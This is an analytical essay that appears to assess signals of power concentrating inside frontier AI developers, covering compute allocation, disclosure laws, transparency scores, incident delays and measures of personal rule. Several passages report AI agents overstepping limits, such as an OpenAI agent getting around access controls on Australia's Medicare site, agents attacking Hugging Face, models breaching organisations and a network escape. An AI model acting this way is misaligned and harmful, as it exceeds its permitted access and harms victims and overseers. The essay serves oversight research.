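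Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its computing power would have become tiny, because the 20% applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 20,000, a little over 1% of the 2025 figure. The true base may have been larger, since "secured" could include chips ordered but not yet received. A promise of a share of current computing power, reported every year, would have avoided both the shrinking share and the uncertainty about the base.

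Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented how the company treated their team. But Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

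This disagreement matters because Sutskever had voted for Altman's dismissal and never returned to work. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. If the shortage worsened because he lost the fight with Altman, that is evidence that Altman's victory weakened a check on Altman's power. If the team was always short of chips, scarcity and commercial priorities may be enough to explain the shortage. Nobody has published how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests, so the refusals alone don't show that leaders singled out this team.

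The dispute came too late to serve as a warning, because Kahn's report appeared after both leaders of the team had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. For the ten months before that, outsiders who relied on the announcement would have thought that safety research had a protected share of the chips.

### Who divides the chips now

In an interview that Business Insider reported in October 2025, Brockman said that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman and Fidji Simo, who then ran its applications business, decided how to split computing power between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research portion. Simo left in July 2026. If Brockman took over her say in the split along with her product responsibilities, it passed to someone who was already among the most powerful people at the company.

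Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs all its work on one pool of computing power and has not explained how it divides that pool between training, research and customers. A shared pool is efficient, but it could let leaders move chips between teams without a purchase or contract that outsiders might notice.

Google says about half of its computing power for AI goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with other divisions. Demis Hassabis presumably has to argue with other Alphabet executives for DeepMind's portion. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's new AI division "industry-leading levels of compute". Because he controls the company, his promise may be more reliable than OpenAI's, but nobody could hold him to it.

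The clearest recent case of reallocation is at SpaceX, which owns xAI. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had about half as much computing power as xAI was using at the end of 2025, although SpaceX was also expanding Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX disclosed these terms because it was about to sell shares to the public, but it wouldn't have had to disclose moving the same number of chips from one xAI team to another.

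When a developer pauses training, someone also has to reallocate the chips. After OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, the chips could have gone to safety research, customers or another project. Any reports of who received them would show whose priorities prevailed.

### Reporting that would make the indicator usable

Without company data, outsiders can estimate total computing power and, at listed companies, track how it is split between research and customers, but they can't tell whether control over the chips is passing to fewer people. Even a large internal shift could go unnoticed, since the estimate for DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million. The best available evidence is indirect, such as complaints from former staff or a named executive taking over decisions about computing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* archives job adverts from OpenAI and Anthropic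 daily, and adverts for staff who plan computing capacity may show which department they would join.

Company data on the two metrics wouldn't be enough either, because neither divides computing by team or person. Experiments that 50 team leaders chose and experiments that one executive chose would both count as "experiments". A statistic that economists use for market concentration would fit the question better. Take each person's share of the internal computing power they allocate, square it, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

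effective number of allocators = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If ten research directors each allocate 10% of the computing power, the effective number is 10. If the chief scientist then takes charge of 55% and the other nine directors keep 5% each, the squared shares sum to 0.325 and the effective number falls to about 3 (1/0.325). Nobody has left, and the total computing power and the capital share are unchanged.

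Ten directors who all follow the chief executive's instructions would still count as ten, so the number can understate how concentrated control is. It can also overstate it if a single large training run takes half the chips for three months, so the company should average the figure over a year.

Companies could easily produce this ratio. Chan and his co-authors expect that companies already track their computing use meticulously to manage costs. Publishing only a ratio would not reveal how many chips a company has or what it uses them for. But Chan and his co-authors consider a breakdown of computing by activity highly sensitive, and they recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals or averages.

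Industry averages would be little use for detecting concentration inside one company. If the effective number fell from 10 to 3 at one of five developers and stayed at 10 at the others, the average would fall only to 8.6. A regulator who saw only the average couldn't tell whether one company had changed a lot or all five had changed a little.

Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing the share of internal inference that goes to models doing sensitive work, such as AI research, averaged over the month before publication. They worry that revealing a large shift towards internal use could push rivals to speed up their own automated research. Where that seems likely, they would keep the figure confidential. A company could rearrange its work for one month to improve the figure, so a quarterly average would be safer. California already requires quarterly summaries of how developers assess catastrophic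 risk from internal use, and these could include the effective number of allocators.

Regulators could independently check how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic use in total, because the companies rent most of their chips and their cloud providers have separate records. To see how a company divides that computing power among teams, an assessor would need its own logs of who ran each job. Logs are harder to fake than an organisation chart, though a company could still label ordinary research as safety work.

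The assessors now working inside OpenAI could start by asking how many requests for extra chips each team made in the past year and how many the leaders refused. If leaders refused safety teams twice as often as other teams with similar needs, the assessors could publish that comparison, which was missing from the Superalignment dispute, without naming a project or a person.

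## What companies disclose, and when

The assessors at OpenAI can compare refused requests for chips only if OpenAI shows them the requests. Most of what outsiders know about control inside AI developers also comes from the developers. Anthropic revealed Model 2 in a risk report and its founders' majority in a prospectus, and OpenAI published its agents' working hours in a blog post. If a company stops publishing such things, its leaders may want to act unobserved, and forecasters lose the facts they would have used to find out.

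The second problem is larger than it looks. In section two, a common sign appeared at 60% of companies where control was concentrating and at 30% of the others, so a forecaster who put the chance of concentration at 10% could lower it to 6% if she didn't see the sign. That assumed she would hear of the sign whenever it occurred. Suppose companies now hide it nine times out of ten. She would then hear of it at 6% of companies where control was concentrating and at 3% of the others. Hearing of it would still double her odds, but hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to 9.7%. If she heard of none of three independent signs like this one, and still assumed she would hear of any that occurred, her estimate would fall to 2%, when it should be about 9%.

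### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Mondaq reported in April 2026 that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to follow detailed steps for meeting them. All three cover models that a company uses internally, but most of the information goes to officials rather than the public.

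| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting on internal use | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments, every three months or on another schedule the developer sets | Summary every three months | High-level framework for managing risk, plus a detailed report on each model placed on the market |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
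| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, reports on released models and, from 2027, an anonymised yearly summary of incidents | Safety framework and reports on released models | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk |

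Cal OES, California's emergency office, quotes the clause that lets a developer choose another "reasonable schedule" for its reports if it informs the office in writing. The clause appears on the office's page for submitting reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Because of this option, a forecaster can't assume that officials hear from every company each quarter.

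Very little of what California's officials receive will reach outsiders. The statute (text on CounselStack) exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the state's public records law, so journalists can't get them through records requests. The office must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. CalMatters (2025) notes that the act applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that all the main developers or their parent companies exceed.

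In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, published in January 2026, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper identify three gaps in these laws, including one in scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively internally", but neither act defines "extensively". A company could argue that use by 40 senior people isn't extensive, so the legal duty might weaken just as access became more concentrated. Those 40 people could also direct thousands of agents, and neither act specifies whether that counts as extensive use.

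Disclosures can also become outdated between updates. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but no single change was large enough to trigger an update under the company's own criteria. The European code addresses this problem better by linking new assessments to changes in a model's capabilities, though the company still judges whether a change is material.

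Officials still can't check what they receive. Both state laws require summaries without the underlying test results, and neither provides for independent verification. In Europe, companies must file detailed reports only for models that reach the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office would mainly see the company's general framework and any serious incidents. (A model might count as marketed once a company builds it into its own internal systems, but nobody has tested that reading.) A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would still have to know which company to ask. New York partly addresses this by making developers register, although the register will list companies and not their models.

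None of the three seems to require a company to report how many people can use its strongest model or how many must approve its use. The European code's commitment on internal governance comes closest, and companies submit their filings under it to the AI Office.

No company or agency appears to have published an internal-use summary by early December 2026. The law keeps the summaries confidential, so the lack of published ones doesn't show whether companies filed them. California's first yearly report on incidents is due in January 2027, but it will combine data from all companies and omit their names and trade secrets. It may also be short, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. National Law Review gives as examples a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

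Delaney and colleagues propose a single standard for internal-use reports that would satisfy all three sets of rules. A developer would write a report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. For Mythos Preview, officials would have received a report about six weeks before the public announcement.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also sought information directly. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack and sued the company on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to his office, the full extent of such incidents is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered "detailed questions" about them. The suit relies on older laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney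 general and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the state's account is right, OpenAI had not fully answered the subpoena after two months, even though California has the most direct reporting law of any state.

### What a fuller account would contain

Charnock and colleagues sort the information they think developers should disclose about internal models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Some items in each category are relevant to control, and the reasons for withholding them differ.

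| Category | Items that bear on control | Likely reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and what share of internal computing they use | Rivals could learn of a new training run, or speed up their own research in response |
| Usage | How long agents run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Rivals could copy working methods, and high autonomy could attract regulators |
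| Safety mitigations | Whether the company logs use and requires a person's approval | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use the details to evade monitoring |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses are prohibited, and how staff can report concerns | Weak procedures would embarrass the company |

Charnock and colleagues expect companies to have these fears, but companies rarely explain why they withhold information. Still, comparing what they withhold is useful, because the fears justify some omissions better than others. Security is a good reason to hide how a monitoring system works but a poor reason to hide which committee approves exceptions. A company that publishes detailed test scores but nothing about governance can't easily blame spies or rivals for the omission, since the test scores would help them more.

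Human review of changes to the training process deserves more attention than it gets. If a company reported that the share of changes reviewed by human experts had fallen from 90% to 20% in a year, that would probably mean far fewer people knew how the next model was being made. A steady 90% would be less reassuring if one person did all the reviewing, so the company should also report the number of reviewers. Charnock and colleagues list the review share as one of the four disclosures they would prioritize, though they think regulators may be the right audience for it.

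Requiring too much disclosure also carries risks. If companies must publish whatever they find out about their own governance, they have a reason not to investigate it. And a company that learns its rivals have weaker procedures can cite those procedures to argue that its own are good enough. Confidential reviews avoid both problems, but they give outsiders no new information.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. This argument works better for false statements than for omissions, because a company that never mentions how many people can use its best model has made no written claim about it that others could contradict.

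### The fall in transparency scores

The longest-running measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities started in 2023. They ask 100 questions about what a company has made public about its leading model and give a point for each satisfactory answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions covered the resources that went into the model, 30 covered the model itself and 36 covered its distribution and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies. Their average was 40.69, compared with averages of 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

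Part of the fall in the average score comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote the questions in 2025 and made several of them harder. They also added four companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop. (The 2024 average also included five companies that the new edition left out.) The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, and the researchers had to compile Anthropic's themselves.

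Some of the fall in scores is real, because a few companies dropped much further than the others under the same new questions. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta went from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI went from second to second last.

A drop in a company's total score is weak evidence that control is concentrating there. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than the year before, and if most of them were not concentrating control, the base-rate rule limits the likelihood ratio to about 9/7, or 1.3. The limit rises to 3 for a drop of more than ten points, which only three of the nine had, but nine companies are too few to rely on. The total also mostly reflects other matters, such as training data and energy use.

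Four of the questions are much closer to the subject. They cover how a company allocates computing power across the teams that build a model (the information missing from the previous section), how it organises the employees who work on the model, what oversight mechanism it has, and how it protects whistleblowers. The question on organisation was new in 2025, so there are no earlier answers to compare, but a forecaster could start recording the answers to these four now and ignore the rest.

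Outside observers should give particular weight to information that a company used to disclose but no longer does, because the company can't easily claim that disclosure is impossible. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Nothing about that suggests that control is concentrating there, but it shows what to look for.

Editions of the index came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. A 2026 edition doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

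### How long companies take to report incidents

Delay in disclosure is easier to measure than openness because it requires only dates. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around access controls on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. It read non-public files and wrote others onto an internal server (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*). Australia and OpenAI both say there is no evidence that it reached patients' records. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who made the breach public on 23 September, called the delay "way too long".

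OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August, during a wider review of its agents prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack. By that account, it took 44 to 74 of the 84 days to notice the breach and the remaining 10 to 40 to tell anyone. The first period suggests poor monitoring, and only the second shows how long people at OpenAI knowingly kept quiet. Australia's government took another 13 days to go public, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts reveal delays in Canberra too.

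Other incidents in 2026 were disclosed after very different delays. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that they were responsible. It announced this the next day. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The network escape that led OpenAI to pause training in September became public within five days.

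| Incident | Event | Developer learned | Developer disclosed | Days from event | Days from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | 84 | 10–40 |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, to the public | 8–10 | 1 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | 30 July, to the public | 91–120 for the earliest | Unclear |
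| Network escape (OpenAI) | 20 September | Probably the same day | By 25 September, to the public | Up to 5 | Up to 5 |

OpenAI reported an attack most quickly when the victim had already disclosed it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were involved, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Australia's systems had detected nothing, so OpenAI could delay its disclosure. It would therefore help to record who disclosed each attack first, because a company that admits attacks only after its victims do is less open than its average delay suggests.

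The time between a company learning of an incident and disclosing it might lengthen as control narrows, because leaders can keep a secret longer when fewer people know it. But a company also needs time to work out what happened, decide whom to notify, and have lawyers review the disclosure, so a single delay of 10 to 40 days fits either explanation. It would be better evidence of narrowing control if a company's delays kept growing while its rivals' stayed the same.

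Average delays can also mislead because forecasters can calculate them only for incidents that become public. CBS News quotes Bonta as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI, and the table has dates for three. Averages can just as easily make a company look worse because it has started looking harder for past incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, its longest delay, by going back through old records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) describes several incidents that OpenAI disclosed well after they occurred, and some of that pattern may reflect the same review.

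The new deadlines might not have helped Australia. California's 15-day limit starts at discovery, so OpenAI would have met the limit if it learned of the breach on or after 26 August. The law also requires notice to California, not Australia. A breach that injured nobody and exposed only statistics and file names would probably not count as a critical safety incident unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

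### Employees and outside evaluators

Employees may disclose what their company does not. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for concerns and to send monthly updates on the investigation to whoever raised the concern. Successful whistleblowers can recover their lawyers' fees, and each breach of the act can cost a company up to $1 million. Starting in 2027, the attorney general will publish an anonymised yearly report on what whistleblowers disclosed.

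The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which leaves out most of the engineers who would notice that they had lost access to the best model. It also covers only reports about dangers to the public or breaches of the act. An employee who reported that the number of people approving releases had fallen from six to two might not be protected, since such a change is usually legal. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. Some staff will also remember that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October after an inquiry into their contacts with outsiders.

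The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* devotes 16 of the 34 questions in its company survey to whistleblowing policies and three to internal deployment. Policies are a useful starting point, but the number of reports made under them would be hard to interpret. Ten reports in a year could mean that a company has many problems or that its staff trust the channel, while none could mean that nothing is wrong or that people are afraid to report.

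Disclosure by outside evaluators doesn't require an employee to risk speaking out. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to letting evaluators work inside it, and ANI reported that Sam Altman promised to match this. OpenAI's agreements with four organisations followed about nine weeks later. METR had already worked at Anthropic from August to October. Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced anything comparable by early December, apart from the outside auditor they agreed to in the White House accord. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around March 2027, so its report is unlikely before then.

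Outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safety filters, and the testers found ways around them that the companies could then fix. These tests examined whether safeguards hold. METR's look at headcount data is the closest anyone has come to studying who is in control.

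Evaluators also have less power than inspectors in other dangerous industries. Kwon and Casper point out that the American nuclear regulator has inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before they start testing. Unlike nuclear plants, AI developers negotiate which employees an evaluator may talk to, and they can decline to renew an agreement that produces an uncomfortable report.

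Evaluators could report on control without revealing any secrets. Each quarter, they could ask the company whether fewer people than before must approve internal use of its strongest model, and publish "yes", "no" or "the company declined to say". Apollo's terms already allow it to report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. A "yes" would still need an explanation, but outsiders would know to ask for one.

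### Why companies go quiet, or suddenly open up

A company can publish less for reasons that have nothing to do with control. For example, it may remove technical details from its reports after an attempted theft. Security would explain that change, but not the removal of safety committee members' names at the same time.

Lawsuits can also make companies disclose less. Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the topics companies are most secretive about, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in 2025. A company that lists its data sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. Since California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the company's lawyers have had a strong reason to limit what it says about the Hugging Face attack and its internal safeguards. If OpenAI discloses less in early 2027, that would therefore be weak evidence that control is concentrating. The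 case could also make more information public, because court filings often contain internal documents that a company would never have released. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states asking OpenAI for answers about the attack, and some of them may also sue.

A company's decision to become more open is hard to interpret. OpenAI signed its agreements with outside evaluators on the day that California sued. The timing may be a coincidence, since such agreements take weeks to negotiate, but a company under investigation has an obvious reason to look cooperative. The evaluators' access is real either way, but a forecaster can't infer from it that OpenAI's leaders have become more willing to be checked.

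A new legal duty can also increase disclosure. Anthropic published its voting arrangements and computing costs in October 2026 because it was selling shares to the public. Anyone counting its disclosures would have seen a sharp rise in openness that month, although the founders had arranged their majority of the votes while the company's drafts were still confidential. New York's law may produce a similar rise across the industry in early 2027.

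A forecaster can count what companies must publish separately from what they choose to publish, because a new law can raise a company's total even as it volunteers less. Suppose she tracks ten items, and a company publishes four of them. A new law then makes three items compulsory, one of which the company already published. A year later it publishes the three compulsory items and two others. Its total has risen from four to five, but it now publishes two of the seven voluntary items, down from three. If the item it dropped is the number of employees with access to the best model, the company has become less open about control even though its total rose.

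## Reading the indicators together

A forecaster might learn within one quarter that a developer has held back a model, lost several safety researchers, rewritten its voting rules, shrunk its research team, moved chips into a new project and stopped publishing its access figures. A single event that left the same people in control could have produced all six signs, so together they may be much weaker evidence that control is concentrating than six signs that arose separately.

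### Six signs or one

Take a forecaster who starts at 10%, and suppose, as an illustration, that each sign has a likelihood ratio of 2. The signs are independent if, once she knows whether control is concentrating, seeing one tells her nothing about whether to expect the others. She can then multiply their ratios:

posterior odds = 1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64/9

That is a probability of 64/73, or about 88%. If all six indicators have the same cause and always appear together, the last five add no evidence, and her estimate should stay at 18%.

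| What the forecaster sees (illustrative) | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One sign | 2 | 18% |
| Six signs with one cause | 2 | 18% |
| Six signs, two from each of three separate causes | 8 | 47% |
| Six independent signs | 64 | 88% |

Ordinary events could change more than one indicator at once. Fast growth adds staff and chips, and a bigger safety team has more departures. A stock market listing changes voting rights, forces disclosure and makes employees rich enough to leave. After an attempted theft, a company may restrict access, delay a release, publish less and dismiss people it suspects of leaking. A company that changes strategy may reassign chips and researchers, and some of the people who lose out will resign.

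Even fairly rare events of this kind can make it badly misleading to multiply the signs' likelihood ratios. Suppose one in five companies where control is not concentrating is going through such an upheaval. Each sign appears at 70% of those companies and at 20% of the calmer ones, for an average of 30%, as in earlier examples. All six signs then appear together at about 2.4% of companies where control is not concentrating, compared with 0.07% if the signs were independent. If control is concentrating, and each sign appears independently 60% of the time, all six appear at 4.7% of companies. The combined likelihood ratio is 4.7/2.4, or about 2, roughly the same as for a single sign. The ratio would be higher if the signs also tended to cluster where control is concentrating, but with these numbers it could not exceed about 25.

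A forecaster can reduce the error by grouping the signs by probable cause before multiplying, and counting each group once. If she knows the company has had an upheaval, she should compare it with others going through the same thing. For example, a change in voting rights is less surprising just before a listing than in a quiet year.

She also has to count the signs that did not appear. With the same 60% and 30%, a missing sign has a likelihood ratio of 40/70, or about 0.57. Three signs present and three absent give a combined ratio of about 1.5 even if all six are independent, which raises a 10% probability only to 14%. An article that listed only the three signs present would make the risk seem much higher.

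### How political scientists measure personal rule

Scholars who study dictatorships have a similar problem. They can't attend the meetings where a ruler bargains with his allies, but they can often find out whom he promoted, what he founded and whom he arrested. They call the concentration of power in one leader "personalism". Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue in *How Dictatorships Work* that the data must reflect how dictators actually make decisions as well as the formal rules.

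Their measure uses eight questions about each dictatorship in each year, which Escribà-Folch and Timoneda set out in *Personalism in Dictatorships*. Four concern civilian institutions:

- Does access to high office depend on personal loyalty to the leader?
- Did the leader create a new support party after taking power?
- Does he control appointments to the party's executive committee?
- Is that committee absent, or does it merely approve his decisions?

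The other four concern the security forces:

- Does he personally control the security apparatus?
- Does he promote loyal officers, or force others to retire?
- Has he created a paramilitary unit or guard loyal to himself?
- Does he imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial?

Adding up the answers would treat every question as equally revealing. Geddes and her co-authors instead use a two-parameter item response model, a method that also serves to score exams in which some questions are harder than others. In its standard form, the chance of a "yes" to question j is:

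P(yes to question j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

Here θ is the leader's personalism, which nobody observes directly. The parameter bⱼ is the level of personalism at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates leaders above that level from leaders below it. Researchers estimate all three from the answers for many leaders and years, then convert θ to a scale from 0 to 1.

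In an invented example, two leaders have θ of 1 and −1, and b is 0 for every question. If a is 2, the chances of a "yes" are 88% and 12%, a likelihood ratio of about 7. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, a ratio of only 1.6. The model therefore estimates the strength of evidence from data, while a forecaster of AI companies has to guess it.

But the model assumes that the answers are independent once θ is known, and a listing or a theft would break that assumption. If six signs often appeared together at AI companies because the companies were going public, the model would find a strong hidden trait behind them. Researchers could easily label that trait "concentration" when it actually reflected preparations to sell shares.

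Nobody knows the true value of θ for any dictator, so researchers have to validate the measure indirectly. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright found that personalism was distinct from how democratic a country was, and that his yearly measure captured changes that existing classifications missed. He also applied the measure to research on which regimes start conflicts and which collapse. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite case comparisons in which this kind of data tracked dictators' gradual accumulation of power better than the alternatives did.

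Other measures of personalism often disagree with it. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared six scholarly measures of personal power in autocracies, each reduced to a yes or no. The correlations between them ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, compared with 0.73 to 0.92 for eight measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all. All six classify Pinochet's Chile as personalist for most of his rule, but they differ on China under Mao. The choice of measure also affected the results. In the main analysis, which allowed for past trends, personalist regimes had significantly lower incomes than other autocracies on only two of the six measures. If specialists with decades of history to work from disagree this much, two careful indices of control at AI companies could easily disagree too.

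### From dictators to chief executives

Most of the eight questions have an equivalent in a company. A forecaster could ask whether senior jobs depend on loyalty to the chief executive, whether he chooses the directors, and whether the board ever votes against him. The equivalent of controlling the security services would be controlling who can use the strongest models and who reads the logs. The closest thing to a private guard might be a large group of AI agents that takes orders only from him.

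The question about founding a party would hardly distinguish the main developers, because founders still run several of them. The nearest political comparison may be a party in a democracy, because its leader, like a company's, can't imprison rivals. *Personalist ruling parties in democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines party personalism by whether the leader has more control over the party than its other senior figures do. A forecaster could apply that test directly to a company's executives.

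There are too few AI companies to estimate the model. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda had data on 466 leaders over six decades, while a forecaster has about five frontier developers and a few years of data. People who study dictatorships can also use evidence that emerged long after a leader fell, but a forecaster has to judge a company while its leaders still decide what to publish.

The order in which dictators gather power is more useful than the scores. Among leaders who took steps to control their government or party, 166 started by appointing loyalists, and 83% of those 166 did so in their first year. In the armed forces, only seven leaders started with purges alone, while 43 started by combining purges with promotions of loyalists. Another 29 purged as a separate second step, on average about six years after the first.

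If companies followed the same order, a forecaster who watched only for dismissals would notice the concentration late. She should also record who gets the senior jobs. An appointment alone is weak evidence, because most new executives bring in people they trust. It matters more when the new person takes over a post that used to be a separate check, as when OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July.

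Of the 466 leaders, 93 have no record of taking any of the eight steps. Apart from Leonid Brezhnev and Burkina Faso's Sangoulé Lamizana, they lasted an average of 2.7 years. A dictator who wants to stay in power usually has to take control of an army and a party, which many people will notice, but a chief executive might get sole use of a powerful model by changing a permission setting.

### An index of power in AI

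In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index to track who has power over whom in AI. It would cover universities, civil society, governments and the technology sector. For each pair of these groups, it would record the resources one side has, how that side can use them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and by how much, and what each side would lose by pressing or refusing a demand. The index is still a concept. Kim and colleagues would settle its details by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds.

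As proposed, this index would miss concentration inside a company. A company could go from 50 decision-makers to one while the technology sector's power over governments stayed the same. But a forecaster could apply the same scheme to pairs inside a company, such as the chief executive and the engineers. It would be especially useful to measure how much a refusal would hurt the company, because an engineer's refusal would hurt it less as AI took over her work, even if her title and formal rights stayed the same.

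Kim and colleagues also warn against reducing power to a single number, since advantages of different kinds may not be comparable. The personalism measure is a single number, which makes it easy to use in statistics. But five companies are too few for statistical analysis, so a forecaster loses little by keeping the indicators separate. The Delphi method could also help with estimating likelihood ratios. Several people could give estimates anonymously, explain their reasons and revise their estimates, so that the most senior person did not set the answer.

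### Rating the six indicators

The ratings below are judgments from the evidence on each indicator, and they apply to the form of the indicator that outsiders can normally see today. A high base rate weakens an indicator because it limits the likelihood ratio.

| Indicator | Likelihood ratio | Base rate | Lead time | Observability | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release gap | Low: safety, cost and commerce also widen it | High: every developer tests models before release | Long: a gap can open before access narrows | Medium: release dates are public, but first internal use often isn't | Easy: a company can stay silent about a model |
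| Safety departures | Low: most people leave without saying who lost power | High: clusters happen by chance in most years | Medium: objectors may leave before a change is complete | High: outsiders notice when well-known people leave | Medium: money can delay an exit, but can't prevent it |
| Governance changes | Medium: they can directly change whose agreement counts | Medium: rules change rarely, except around listings | Short: the new rule may itself be the narrowing | High at listed companies: the law requires filings | Hard: false filings risk prosecution |
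| Headcount | Low: totals mostly reflect sales and products | Medium: research teams shrink for many reasons | Short: hiring may continue until automation is nearly complete | Low: companies don't report the core team | Easy: managers can change job titles |
| Computing power | Low: research spending is rising at most developers | High: companies reallocate chips constantly | Long: chips can move before job titles do | Low: the split between teams is secret | Medium: bills are reliable, but project labels aren't |
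| Disclosure | Low: lawsuits and security also cause silence | High: seven of nine companies scored lower in 2025 | Medium: leaders may go quiet before they act | High: anyone can compare two reports | Easy: extra pages on other subjects hide an omission |

Governance has the best ratings, but they apply only to formal power, and OpenAI's board learned in 2023 how little effect formal power can have. The two indicators with the longest lead times, the release gap and computing power, are among the weakest as evidence. Several of the ratings would improve with more specific facts, such as a sharp cut in the number of people with access to the best model, or a safety committee's loss of its veto.

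### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Here are the main events of 2026 at the two companies with the fullest public record, along with one reading that points to control concentrating and one that doesn't.

| Sign | Evidence | Reading that favours concentration | Reading that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gap | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and kept its mathematics model internal | Insiders alone control its strongest systems | It also paused its own training, and its safety reasons were specific |
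| | Anthropic used Model 2 but did not plan to release it | Outsiders can't tell who has full access | Staff used it heavily, and its lead looked modest |
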